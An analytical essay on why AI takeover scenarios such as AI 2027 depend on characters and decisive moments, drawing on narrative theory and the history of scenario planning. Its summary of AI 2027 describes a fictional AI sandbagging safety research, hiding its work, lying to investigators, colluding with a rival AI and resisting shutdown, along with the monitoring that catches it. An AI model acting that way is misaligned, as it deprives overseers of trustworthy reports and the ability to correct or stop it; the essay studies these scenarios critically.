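# Why AI takeover scenarios turn on characters and decisive moments

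## What is an AI takeover scenario, and what counts as a protagonist or a decisive moment?

An AI takeover scenario is a written account of how artificial intelligence systems could take control of the future from humans. Forecasters and safety researchers write these accounts to turn an abstract danger into a series of events that readers can follow and dispute step by step. Many are stories in which events have dates, companies and governments pursue aims, and a person or committee makes a choice that determines what happens afterward.

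*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is the best-known example. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose newest AI system shows signs of working against the people who built it. A joint committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system. The committee votes 6–4, and the story then splits into two endings, one in which the company races on and humanity dies, and another in which it slows down and people stay in control.

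The scenario makes a great deal depend on a vote by ten people. The authors may have included the vote because they expect one or because a story needs one, and the reason affects what a reader should do with the scenario. Readers who expect a vote will care about who sits on the committee, while those who think years of commercial and military pressure had already fixed the result will consider the committee unimportant and look for ways to relieve that pressure.

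### The ideas behind the stories

Developers cannot write goals directly into a modern AI system. They train a neural network on huge amounts of text and then on tasks, rewarding good results, and afterwards infer from its behaviour what it has learned. A system is misaligned when the aims it picked up in training differ from the ones its developers intended. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's training mostly rewards success at hard tasks, and rewards honesty only where somebody can check it, so the system comes to treat honesty as a constraint to work around. *AI 2027* compares the system to a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must, with a warning about anthropomorphism.

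In AI 2027, superintelligence means a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. An AI takeover happens when misaligned systems gain so much control that people can no longer correct them or switch them off. It can begin without an attack, as when OpenBrain's staff voluntarily hand over the company's daily operations and cybersecurity because the system is good at both.

In automated AI research, AI systems design better AI systems. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure it with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, a company gets as much research done in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. In their story the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and about 50 by September 2027, when a year of progress in algorithms takes roughly a week. The plot depends heavily on this assumption. If research moves that fast, politicians have to settle in one autumn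 a question they would normally argue over for a decade, and any single meeting matters more.

### Four kinds of text about the future

A probability forecast assigns probabilities to many possible outcomes. In the one that accompanies *AI 2027*, several forecasters estimate when a company will first have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply. All of them put 2027 among the most likely years. But Eli Lifland's median was 2030 after he allowed for factors outside the model, and a revision in July 2025 pushed the forecast's median back by a year and a half. A forecast like this doesn't need characters, and readers can score it against what happens.

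A scenario story tells a forecast or a warning as a dated sequence of events, along one path or a few branching ones. *AI 2027*, for example, gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal while conceding that it depicts one of many possible futures. It offers a best guess, concrete enough for others to find the mistakes in it. Unlike a forecast, a story has to happen in a particular year. *AI 2027* uses 2027 because that was its authors' modal (single most likely) year for human-level AI, although their medians were somewhat later. They also consider the story much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, a change that a reader caught up in the plot will not notice. They think the later developments could plausibly run about five times faster or slower than written.

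Planning scenarios come in sets, and their writers do not ask anyone to believe a particular one. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett 2014) describes two early corporate cases. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric wrote four alternative futures for the American consumer market by 1980, and Pierre Wack's team at Royal Dutch Shell wrote two for international oil to the year 2000. Only Wilson's team attached intuitive probabilities to its futures. Planning scenarios are meant to prepare managers for whichever future arrives by having them think through several.

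*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of ways to think about where AI is going, lists Ann Leckie's Imperial Radch trilogy and Martha Wells's Murderbot Diaries among many other works of fiction. Avin points out that novelists have to sell books, and that there is no particular reason to expect an entertaining story to be a sound guide to the future. Critics don't usually hold novelists to account for misleading readers about it. Avin also describes a pressure to embody artificial minds in fiction, because a robot or an android is easier to grasp than a network or a swarm of programs. The same pressure could plausibly lead writers to represent an industry as one company, or a government as one president.

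In practice readers mix these promises up. In Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, a journalist who once published a book of hypothetical scenarios recalls that readers asked for advice even after being told not to base decisions on the book. The journalist also accuses writers across the genre of starting with an apocalyptic ending and working backwards. According to *AI 2027*, its team wrote the first period, then the next, until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again, without aiming for any particular ending. This account answers the charge of working backwards, but it doesn't explain why they chose one event over another at each step.

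### One event, told twice

Suppose that a freight company adopts an AI system to run its warehouses, and that the system is unsafe: it sometimes falsifies inspection records.

In one telling, on a Tuesday in March, the chief operating officer reads a memo from the safety team, which wants six more months of tests. A rival announced a similar system that morning. She thinks about it over lunch and signs the contract.

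In another scenario, the company tries the system in one warehouse. A manager there gets an exemption from the usual three-week review. The reviewer leaves for another job and nobody replaces him. A large customer wants faster deliveries. Somebody copies the exemption form for a second warehouse, then for eleven more. After two years the system runs everything, and no one at the company can name the day they adopted it.

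The executive in the first version is a protagonist, meaning a person, group or machine whose aims and choices drive the events of a story. A writer who says that "the company wanted the contract" has made the firm a collective character, a single actor with beliefs and aims, though it consists of hundreds of people who want different things. The signature is a decisive moment, a short event on which the story's outcome depends. If the writer adds a second continuation in which the executive refuses to sign, the signature also becomes a branch point, the place where a scenario splits. A story with a single ending may have a decisive moment but no branch point, and a planner may branch scenarios on something nobody decides, such as the price of oil.

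The second version describes a diffuse process, in which many small actions and pressures produce a change and no single choice settles it. A writer would turn this into the first version through compression, which means replacing many people, places or months with a few so that a reader can follow. Here, the writer would replace a dozen managers with one executive, and two years of events with a single lunch.

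Compression changes a factual claim as well as the style. In the first version, a refusal in March keeps the system out. In the second, somebody could take back any one of the concessions and the system would still arrive, perhaps a month later. A writer who calls a moment decisive is therefore claiming that a different choice would have changed the outcome, and that claim can be wrong. Leaving out everyone else loses little if the executive had the power to stop the purchase, but if she did not, the writer has invented a cause. Real cases often fall somewhere between, since the reviewer's departure, for example, may have mattered a good deal more than the customer's impatience. A decisive moment's convenience for the plot is therefore not enough reason to dismiss it.

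Collective characters need the same care. In *AI 2027*, about 300,000 copies of the system Agent-4 are running at once by September 2027, and OpenBrain's staff have come to speak of "Agent-4" as one thing that thinks and acts. Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that an individual copy has no drive to avoid being shut down but the collective does, much as a firm may fight for its survival although its employees come and go. The collective character is therefore part of the forecast rather than shorthand, and readers can dispute it as such.

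### From the stage to the RAND Corporation

The word "scenario" was used in theatre long before planners borrowed it. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, trace it from the Latin word for a stage to Italy's commedia dell'arte, where a scenario contained the plot and backstage instructions for props and scene changes. Early film-makers used the word for a simple list of scenes in order. The website Screenplayology reproduces Georges Méliès's 1902 scenario for *A Trip to the Moon*, a numbered list that describes each scene in a few words, starting with a congress at an astronomers' club and moving on to the workshops and the foundries.

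Herman Kahn, a mathematical physicist who joined the RAND Corporation, the American military research institute, in 1947, brought the word "scenario" into the study of the future. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) describes him as an expert in Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a probability by playing out many random trials. For example, one can estimate the odds of winning at solitaire by dealing a thousand games and counting the wins. Kahn came to distrust such calculations as a guide to policy. In a 1957 RAND survey, he and his colleague Irwin Mann distinguished statistical uncertainty, the random variation that mathematics can handle, from "real uncertainty", which arises because people start from different assumptions and want different things. No computer could determine how a general should weigh civilian lives against military ones. Kahn turned to invented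 sequences of events for problems of this sort.

Kahn got the term "scenario" from Leo Rosten, a humorist and writer. Hollywood had by then switched to "screenplay", but Rosten apparently thought that word wasn't dignified enough and suggested the older one. According to the account that Spaniol and Rowland pass on, Kahn liked "scenario" because it emphasized making a story or myth more than forecasting.

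In 1961 Kahn left RAND and helped to found the Hudson Institute, which later sold his method to governments and corporations. His book with Anthony Wiener, *The Year 2000* (1967), defines scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events made for "focusing attention on causal processes and decision-points", a definition that later planners repeat (quoted in Aligica, *Uncertainty, Human Action, and Scenarios*). Kahn and Wiener wanted a scenario to show how a situation might come about step by step, and "what alternatives exist, for each actor, at each step" for preventing it, diverting it or helping it along. One use that Kahn listed was to show how individual political personalities influence matters that analysts would otherwise treat abstractly. Daniel Bell, the sociologist who chaired the commission behind the study, similarly described its "alternative futures" as the likely results of different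 choices, laid out for policy-makers (quoted in American Scientist, 1998).

The method included actors and choices from the beginning, so usefulness is another possible source of the 6–4 vote, besides belief and storytelling. Kahn wrote for people who had to make decisions, and a sequence of events without a decision in it would have given them nothing to do. An analyst who looks for decision points will also tend to find them, whether or not the outcome depended on them.

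Kahn and Wiener also described the future as a diffuse process, in the same year that they wrote about decisive moments. Their article in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967) rests on a "multifold trend" that nobody chooses. It has thirteen strands, including urbanization, literacy, population growth and a rising capacity for mass destruction. They traced most of these back for centuries and expected them to continue for at least thirty-three more years. From this trend they drew a "surprise-free" projection that left out major wars, revolutions and depressions, though they admitted that such dramatic events had dominated the century so far.

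According to Millett, the corporate planners Wilson at General Electric and Wack at Shell then changed the meaning of "scenario" from a sequence of events to a set of alternative end states, regardless of the steps that led there. Spaniol and Rowland collected 77 definitions of a scenario, mostly from the tradition that grew out of Shell's work, and counted the words. "Future" occurs 85 times, "story" 18 times and "environment" 11 times, but "decision", "choice" and "actor" are not among the 26 most common terms. Many of the definitions refer instead to outside forces over which the people using the scenario have little or no control. Word counts are a crude test of what planners do, but these fit the shift that Millett describes. The dramatic sense survived in places. Zentner (1980), in *War games for the board room*, still told managers that a scenario is "a synopsis of a dramatic plot".

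Today's AI scenarios are closer to Kahn's than to Shell's, since they go step by step and have actors who make choices. But *AI 2027* is meant as a prediction, while Kahn and his followers kept reminding readers that scenarios are not predictions.

### The main AI scenarios

How to judge a scenario's decisive moments depends on its stated purpose. If it is a prediction, the authors should be able to defend each one as likely. A recommendation may include a moment because the authors want somebody to bring it about, and a warning may include one because they want somebody to prevent it. Two of the stories below are more about jobs and European politics than AI takeover, but they take the same form and have reached some of the same readers.

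- August 2021: Daniel Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like*. A prediction. He and his later co-authors concede that it got many things wrong, and credit it with foreseeing sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, more than a year before ChatGPT.
- April 2025: Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, *AI 2027*. A prediction. The authors wrote the catastrophic ending first, as the more plausible one, and added the hopeful ending later; they do not offer either as a plan.
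- 2026: Citrini Research, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. A warning about unemployment among office workers, which according to Gizmodo caused share prices to dip.
- 2026: eight AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, *Europe 2031*. A warning to European governments about depending on other countries for AI.
- 2026: AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from the group behind *AI 2027*. Its authors call it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and think it plausible enough to aim for.

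## Why does a story need someone who acts and a moment when things could go either way?

Theorists have argued since antiquity about what turns a list of events into a story. Some of their answers imply that a storyteller has to add or leave out certain things, whatever the storyteller believes. If so, a forecaster who chooses to write a story has accepted some of its contents in advance.

### One action, one change of fortune

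In the *Poetics*, his fourth-century BC work on Greek tragedy and epic, Aristotle argues that a tragedy imitates an action, "and an action implies personal agents", whose character and thinking cause what they do. He ranks plot above character, and says a tragedy could exist without character but not without action. On this view, a tragedy needs people because someone has to carry out the action, and our interest in them as individuals is secondary.

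The plot must also concern one action, and having one hero isn't enough to ensure that. Homer left out of the *Odyssey* how Odysseus pretended to be mad when the Greek army was gathering, because that episode had no necessary or probable connection with the rest. By Aristotle's test, a part doesn't belong if the whole holds together without it. History lacks this unity. The Greeks fought at Salamis and in Sicily at the same time, but the two battles didn't lead towards a single result. Homer didn't try to tell the whole Trojan War either, because nobody could have taken it all in at once.

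Aristotle thought a plot should be short enough to remember and long enough for a character's fortune to change. In the best plots, it changes through a reversal, when an action has the opposite of its intended effect. A messenger comes to free Oedipus from his fears about his mother, but ruins him by revealing who he is. Aristotle thought a reversal worked best when it coincided with a recognition, a change from ignorance to knowledge, and when both followed from earlier events.

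Much of Aristotle's advice would suit a forecaster. He wants events to follow from one another by "probability or necessity", and he says the poet should describe what may happen and leave what did happen to the historian. But he also wants the poet to arouse pity and fear, and he accepts an error if it makes the effect more striking. He advises the poet to prefer "probable impossibilities to improbable possibilities". A forecaster has to prefer the improbable possibilities, because some improbable thing happens every year.

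He also explains how Homer makes lies believable. If one thing would lead to a second, and the audience knows the second is true, they wrongly conclude that the first is true too. A scenario can mislead readers in the same way even if every step in it is sound. Suppose a scheming AI would pass its safety tests, and today's systems pass theirs. Their passing fits the story, but it is poor evidence of scheming because an honest system would pass too.

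### What a chronicle lacks

The monks of St Gall, in what is now Switzerland, kept annals, which listed the years with a few words beside some of them. For 709 they recorded a hard winter and the death of a duke, for 710 a poor harvest, for 711 nothing, and for 712 floods. For 732 they recorded that Charles Martel fought the Saracens at Poitiers on a Saturday, but not who won.

Hayden White discusses these annals in *The Value of Narrativity in the Representation of Reality* (1980), which compares three ways of writing about the past. Annals list events by year. A chronicle follows a subject, such as a king or a monastery, in chronological order but breaks off without concluding. Only a historical narrative has a plot and an ending. White thinks historians impose that ending on events that had none, and do so for a moral purpose, to show what the events meant and who was in the right. Following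 Hegel, he connects the growth of historical narrative with conflicts over law and morality.

The choice of plot also affects which facts a writer includes. *Stories About History* (2002) summarises White's earlier argument that historians turn events into a romance, comedy, tragedy or satire, and that each plot gives them a different way to judge what is relevant. Someone telling the development of AI as a tragedy will keep the warning that the company ignored and drop the one that proved a false alarm, which a comedy might feature prominently.

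White seems to go too far in suggesting that writers always add the endings. Elections have winners and companies go bankrupt, and the people involved were often waiting for that result. Finding an ending in a scenario therefore does not prove that its writers invented it. Still, his argument is stronger against a forecast than against a history. A historian who ends a book in 1815 knows what came next, and critics can object to the stopping place, but there are no later events against which to check the ending of a takeover scenario. Takeover is also a dispute about who has rightful authority, and White would expect a writer to supply a moral for that kind of subject.

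### A sea in the leading role

Fernand Braudel's *The Mediterranean and the Mediterranean World in the Age of Philip II* (1949) is perhaps the most famous attempt to write history without heroes. It begins with mountains, climate and sea routes, then moves on to economies and empires. Only the third part covers battles and treaties, which Braudel compared to foam on the waves.

The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur argued in *Time and Narrative* that Braudel had still told a story. According to *La narración histórica en la teoría de Paul Ricoeur*, Ricoeur found a plot behind the structures and trends, with the Mediterranean as a "quasi-character". In this plot, roughly, the sea loses its place at the centre of the world as the Spanish and Ottoman empires turn away from each other and power moves to the Atlantic. Braudel even closes his book with the death of a king.

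Ricoeur argued, without suggesting that Braudel thought the sea had wishes, that a historian can give a society or a nation the role that a person has in an ordinary story, because it consists of people who belong to it. Readers will then follow its fortunes as they would a person's. We would therefore expect that if a writer leaves individuals out of a scenario, collective characters will replace them. *AI 2027* fits this prediction, since it has almost no named people, but a company, two governments and an AI system all have plans.

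This is a weak test, though, since companies and governments do make plans. The idea of a quasi-character is also very broad. If a sea qualifies, almost any subject would seem to, and a critic who can find a quasi-character in any book is no longer testing the theory. A stricter version would count only groups to which the writer gives beliefs and aims. By that standard, Braudel came closer to writing without a protagonist than Ricoeur allowed, although he still needed one thing to follow from beginning to end.

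### Shadows from ahead and from the side

In *Prosaics and Other Provocations*, Gary Saul Morson (2013), a scholar of Russian literature, calls time open when more than one thing can happen next. In a well-made plot, time is closed, although the characters don't know it. Every event has one cause inside the story and another in the design of the whole, which is why Morson calls structure "the literary counterpart of providence". Othello gives in to jealousy for reasons of his own, and also because he is in a tragedy.

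Foreshadowing lets the reader see that design early. *In the Sideshadows* (Gibson, 2021) gives the example of Juliet, who says when she first sees Romeo that if he is married, her grave will be her wedding bed. In *Narrative and Freedom* (1994), Morson offers an alternative called sideshadowing, in which the writer shows what happened alongside other things that could just as easily have happened.

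In *Foregone Conclusions*, Bernstein (1996) makes the related argument that foreshadowing demeans the openness of ordinary moments. Much of the book concerns writing about the Holocaust, and Swanson notes in a review that Bernstein recommends sideshadowing for fiction on that subject. Bernstein also describes "backshadowing", in which a writer who knows the outcome judges people in the past as though they should have known it too. Forecasters can do this from an imagined future. A scenario that ends in catastrophe makes the official who approved a safety report look foolish, though her evidence may have been no worse than that behind many approvals that did no harm.

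Morson sees a use for stories, and forecasters could quote him in their defence. Nobody needs a story about the orbit of Mars, because an equation gives the planet's position on any date and no particular date matters. People need stories when the present moment can change what comes next. A graph would be enough to describe the future of AI if existing trends had already settled it. Otherwise, a story is the right form, and moments of choice belong in it.

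But Morson's favourite example has a great many such moments. In *War and Peace*, Prince Andrei expects the next day's battle to depend on "a hundred million diverse chances", such as which side runs and which man is killed. A story with one fork is much simpler than this. Morson also criticises "what-if" history for treating a single moment as open, although nothing about that moment was unique. A historian supposes that Lord Halifax, who favoured negotiation, won the cabinet debate of May 1940 and that Britain sued for peace, then usually describes only one course of events from there. If ten moments could each go two ways, there are 1,024 possible paths. A story that forks once shows two of them and implies that the other nine moments did not matter.

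Two endings are better than one, but no one would read 1,024. Morson suggests a method for historians that takes less work. At each step, they describe several things that could have happened, then follow the one that did. A forecaster could do this with a sentence or two at each date.

A story's outcome can also depend on what many people do. Gibson points to pandemic projections from the summer of 2021, in which modellers at the University of Washington expected infections to level off at about 300,000 a day, or about a tenth of that if everyone wore a mask. Both outcomes start from the same present, and which one happens depends on what millions of people do each morning. Giving a story two possible endings restores a little openness, but most of it is lost if the ending depends only on one choice by one small group.

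### Stories about people and stories about institutions

Tufekci's (2019) Scientific American essay, *The Real Reason Fans Hate the Last Season of Game of Thrones*, distinguishes psychological from sociological storytelling. In psychological stories, the inner life of a few characters explains what happens. In sociological stories, the characters still make choices, but institutions, incentives and events shape those choices, and the story can go on without any one character. *Game of Thrones* spent its first season building up Ned Stark and then killed him. *The Wire*, a drama about Baltimore, moved from the dockers' union to the schools to the press, and each season centred on an institution more than on a person. This fits Ricoeur's view that collective entities, such as nations, can serve as characters in a narrative.

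Tufekci's best example comes from near the end of *Game of Thrones*, when Daenerys, a queen who began by freeing slaves, burns a city that has already surrendered. Tufekci thinks the television writers almost certainly got this ending from the novelist but changed the reason for it. Earlier seasons had shown her reliance on war and dragons gradually changing her, but one of the writers said in an interview that Daenerys decides on the spot, when she sees her family's old castle. Viewers who accept the gradual explanation might conclude that rulers need elections and other checks on their power, while those who accept the sudden one might mostly conclude that people need a calmer ruler.

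Sociological stories can also get causes wrong, because a writer who distrusts heroes and villains can mistake a decision that mattered for a symptom of social conditions. Tufekci doubts that replacing the head of a large technology company would change much unless the incentives changed too, which is plausible. But she also argues that killing Hitler in infancy would very likely not have mattered much, because another demagogue would probably have appeared. One might have, but a different demagogue might not have invaded the Soviet Union or ordered the same murders.

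Two writers on the environment complain that slow harm suits neither novels nor news. In *The Great Derangement* (2016), the novelist Amitav Ghosh argues that serious modern fiction grew up around the regular life of the middle classes and the moral adventures of individuals. In such novels, he says, freak weather seems contrived and large groups of people hardly appear. Ghosh was caught in a tornado in Delhi in 1978 and never managed to put it into a novel. Rob Nixon, in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), describes harm that builds up gradually and out of sight, such as poison seeping from a waste site, and gets less attention than explosions and collapsing towers.

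The novelists Ghosh describes avoid freak events, while the news editors Nixon describes want them, so not all storytelling favors sudden turns. But Ghosh and Nixon both complain that writers have trouble with harm that involves great numbers of people and has no visible culprit.

### Six pressures on a forecaster

These arguments suggest six ways that writing a forecast as a story could alter it. A careful writer can resist any of them, but the descriptions below assume the writer doesn't.

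1. Few actors. Readers can keep track of perhaps two companies, so the writer leaves out the others, and the choices of the ones that remain look more powerful than they would be. Suppose that a company facing bad test results has an 80% chance of pausing. In a story with one company, there is an 80% chance that development stops. With ten companies that decide independently, the chance that all of them stop is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. Real companies watch and copy one another, so the true figure would probably fall somewhere between.

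2. Readable motives. Aristotle's agents act from character and thought, and a reader wants to know what OpenBrain or Beijing is after. The forecast will then have too many plans in it and too few accidents, quarrels between departments and forms that nobody read. For an AI system the risk is greater, because a motive that a reader finds easy to follow is likely to be a human one.

3. Short time spans. Aristotle notes that tragedy tries to keep within a single day, and that a concentrated effect gives more pleasure than a diluted one. A forecaster who follows him will put events too close together and leave no time for courts, rivals or voters to respond. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, defends the practice in fiction about military crises: shortening time lets readers see how escalation works, which paperwork and noise would hide in a real crisis. That is a fair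 defence of a teaching story. It does not help one whose dates are supposed to be predictions.

4. Visible causes. In a good plot each event brings about the next, and the writer cuts whatever leads nowhere. The chain in the forecast then looks tighter than any real sequence would. Coincidences go, and so do background causes such as interest rates or staff turnover, which seldom make a scene.

5. A reversal. The writer looks for a point at which things turn, and will tend to overrate sudden change and underrate drift. Aristotle's preference for a reversal that comes with a recognition adds a less obvious error. The characters find out the truth just when they have to choose, so the forecast has a clear warning in it, arriving in time for somebody to hold a meeting. A real danger might give only ambiguous signs, or give the clear one three years too late.

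6. An ending. If White is right, readers want to know how it came out and what it meant. Extinction and a safe, rich future both do this well. A world in which AI systems run some ministries badly, people have won back control of others, and everyone is still arguing about it does not, and a forecaster may give it less space than its probability deserves.

Some of the six make a forecast gloomier, and others make it less so. Short time spans and a preference for plots make takeover look nearer and more deliberate, while a clear warning and a small cast make it look easier to stop.

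### Are these only the habits of one tradition?

Aristotle was describing the plays he knew, and most of the others draw on European novels and histories. Le Guin, in *The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction* (1986), argues that this idea of a story came from the wrong people. Early humans in warm regions lived mostly on gathered plants, but the mammoth hunters came home with the exciting tales, and everyone else became part of the hero's story. She says those tales gave us the notion that a narrative should fly like a spear from start to target and must be about conflict. Le Guin, a novelist herself, prefers to think of a novel as a bag that holds people and things in relation to one another. The novel may include conflict, but its purpose is not to resolve that conflict or bring everything to rest.

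The annals of St Gall are an older exception, with no protagonist, reversal or conclusion. The introduction to a translation, *The Greater Annals of St. Gall*, describes them as a store of the monastery's memory and identity, so they were not failed histories. Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) is another exception, covering some two billion years and eighteen human species with very few individual characters.

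The reply refutes the claim that written accounts of change must have all six features. White's theory can't support that claim, because he doesn't count annals as narrative. If we define a story as a text with an ending, the fact that all stories have endings is no evidence about what readers can follow.

It does less for a forecaster who wants a large audience. The monks wrote for a community that already cared about its own floods and harvests and could fill in the rest from memory. Le Guin admits that it is hard to make a gripping tale out of picking oats, adding only "I didn't say it was impossible". The oat-gatherers in her essay have names and tell jokes, so her alternative to the hero's story still has characters. Stapledon escapes the short time span more completely than anyone, yet his species rise, long for things and fall much as a person might, as Ricoeur would predict. He also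 keeps at least one decisive moment, when trouble at a single mine sets off a disaster that kills nearly all of the first human species.

The six pressures are therefore not equally strong. Stories have succeeded with long time spans, loose endings or no reversals, so a forecaster has less excuse for avoiding these. Writers find it much harder to do without someone or something to follow, and those who came closest were monks who had no need to win over strangers.

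## Who acts, and what settles the outcome, in the best-known AI takeover scenarios?

AI takeover scenarios all give readers someone or something to follow, but it is seldom a named person. Readers can check this by asking of each story who has a name, who acts without one, which event settles the outcome, and which causes stay in the background. Background causes are the easiest to miss because they often get only half a sentence or a footnote.

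### A cast of job titles

*AI 2027* features two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, and a line of AI systems that runs from Agent-0 to Agent-5. It also names some real institutions, such as the New York Times and the Department of Defense. Most of the people are identified only by role: the President, presidential advisers, OpenBrain's CEO, China's General Secretary, and below them a safety team, a whistleblower and a spy. Peter Thiel is named in the hopeful ending, where he gets a flying car, but no named person makes a decision in either ending.

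Even the unnamed characters have thoughts and motives. The General Secretary has long dreamed of building up manufacturing and distrusts software companies, but hawks in his party talk him into an all-out AI programme. In August 2027 the President begins to worry that AI systems might be flattering him to betray him later, as people have done. The CEO "feigns neutrality" in front of a committee, which only a narrator with access to his thoughts could know.

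In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies' claims, reads all this as a thriller. He quotes the passage about the troubled President as an example of the style and suggests that Netflix should buy the rights. He also complains that the story moves to politics when the engineering detail runs short. Readers learn how far Agent-3 has come partly from a White House briefing, after which the President's advisers agree that human-level AI is close. Readers who are following the President's reaction may not ask how the system was built.

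Marcus's criticism is only partly fair. In the section set two months before the briefing, *AI 2027* has long technical boxes on how OpenBrain trained Agent-3. One covers "neuralese", a method that lets a model pass its internal numbers back to itself instead of writing its reasoning in words. Marcus considers this science-fiction jargon, but the box cites a 2024 paper in which researchers at Meta built a version of it. He is right, though, that the presidential scenes also help persuade readers, apart from the technical explanations.

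In 2026 a reader on the forum LessWrong described the same text in almost opposite terms, as having "minimal characters, maximal scope". The reader said it lacked modern fiction's interest in character and reminded them of Olaf Stapledon's future histories. By this reader's count, the only named characters are two countries, their leading AI companies and the AI systems.

Most of the disagreement between the LessWrong reader and Marcus goes away if groups can count as characters. The LessWrong reader was looking for individuals with their own histories and found none. Marcus noticed that somebody is always suspecting, fearing or scheming, and in a thriller that can be a company as easily as a spy. OpenBrain wants to win, China fears falling behind, and Agent-4 hides its work from both. Popular histories of the Cold War create plenty of suspense with "Moscow" and "Washington" in the same way.

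The President does not fit this explanation, because he is one man. The text gives him moods but no party, past or temperament that would set him apart from another president, and it attributes his suspicion to his profession ("like all politicians"). This affects the forecast as well as the style. If any president would have made the same choices, the cause lies in the pressures on presidents, and it doesn't matter who he is. But if only some would have, the outcome depends on who won the last election, and the story omits that cause.

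The two readers also describe different parts of the story. Stapledon's scale appears near the end of the catastrophic version, where the machines go from a plague in 2030 to rings of satellites around the sun by 2035 in a few paragraphs. Marcus better describes the part that decides the outcome, the autumn of 2027, which reads like a thriller, with a memo, a leak and a vote in quick succession.

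### From a memo to a vote

The chain starts in September 2027, when Agent-3, the older system that checks Agent-4's work, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4 and finds that they get better at some safety research. Noise should make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was deliberately doing the work badly and that the noise interfered. Probes that read the network's internal activity also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover when its task gives it no reason to. But the probes sometimes raise false alarms, so none of this is proof.

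OpenBrain's safety researchers circulate a memo. In a series of tense meetings, they ask the company to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent successor. The leadership is interested but does not agree, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. By the time any committee exists, the company has already turned down a pause once.

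In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. The White House, already nervous about the AI and the company's power, expands its contract with OpenBrain to create the joint Oversight Committee. It also considers replacing the CEO but backs off when employees protest. The worried researchers then ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give away America's lead. As a compromise, the CEO offers to give Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed.

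The committee would have had nothing to vote on if any of these links had failed, and at least two of them are weak. In a footnote, *AI 2027* calls it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4. With no memo and no committee, Agent-4 would have designed its successor much as it does in the catastrophic ending, and the same disaster would have followed without a decisive moment. The whistleblower is the other weak link. In May, when the government required security clearances for OpenBrain's staff, the company sidelined or fired people sympathetic to AI safety, fearing they might talk to the press. If it had been a little more thorough, the October leak might not have happened.

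*AI 2027* then splits into two endings at the committee's vote, where two members changing sides would reverse the result. In the slowdown ending, the committee "votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess", and humanity survives. In the race ending, it "votes 6–4 to continue internal use of Agent-4", and humanity goes extinct.

Nothing in the story explains why those two vote differently in the two endings. The slowdown ending attributes the vote to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fear of misalignment, but the leak, the subpoenas and the researchers' briefing all happen before the story divides, so they precede the vote in the race ending too. The race ending gives no reason for its vote and only describes how the leaders then convince themselves too easily that a few quick fixes have solved the problem. This may be an honest way to write about a close decision, but it gives a reader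 who wants the slowdown little idea of how to get the two votes.

### How much the vote decides

In the race ending, people make several more choices before they lose control. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which OpenBrain starts using "after some debate". The committee then gives Agent-5 more autonomy. In November, the General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while winning, he nods, and the race continues. Even in December, Agent-5 avoids an open coup because people could probably still switch it off, and the narrator calls this the last month in which humans had any plausible chance.

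According to the story, a different answer from the President in November, a month after the committee had supposedly settled the matter, might still have saved everyone. The committee's vote is the branch point because the writers divided the text there, but humanity loses control over the course of about two months and at least three further decisions. The LessWrong reader put the turning point at the leak and the climax much later, at a secret bargain between the American and Chinese AIs.

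A vote to slow down isn't enough by itself either. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first leaves Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory its copies use to communicate. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their earlier work and catch them telling contradictory lies. Only this evidence persuades the leadership to shut Agent-4 down. Meanwhile, DeepCent is catching up. The President responds with the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry. He shuts down the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Without that order, the six members who voted to slow down might just have handed the lead to someone else.

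### Ten votes and what lies behind them

The result of a vote like this can depend heavily on what happened before the meeting. Suppose that ten members vote independently and that slowing needs six votes. If each member arrives at the meeting with a 30% chance of voting to slow, the chance of getting at least six votes is just under 5%. If each member's chance is 70% instead, it is about 85%.

Now suppose that every member starts at 0.3 and a campaigner makes one of them certain to vote for slowing. The chance of a slowdown rises from about 5% to about 10%. That is a good result for one conversation, but it's small beside the 80 points gained by moving everyone from 0.3 to 0.7.

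Some conditions in the story could sway all ten committee members. The main argument against slowing down is that DeepCent is only two months behind. If it were two years behind, most of that argument would disappear before the committee met. Better tools for reading a network's internal activity would also make a slowdown more likely, since Agent-4's defenders rely on the evidence being inconclusive. So would a different way of choosing the committee, whose company members stand to lose power in a slowdown. The story spends a few clauses on each of these causes, but branches into two endings at the vote.

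The matching 6–4 margins are also a little misleading, because they could easily make the two endings look about equally likely. If each member has a 0.3 chance of voting to slow, a 6–4 vote to continue has a probability of about 20%, and a 6–4 vote to slow less than 4%. The two results are equally likely only if each member's chance is 0.5. *AI 2027* presents the race ending as the one its writers found most plausible, which suggests that they would put the typical member's chance below 0.5.

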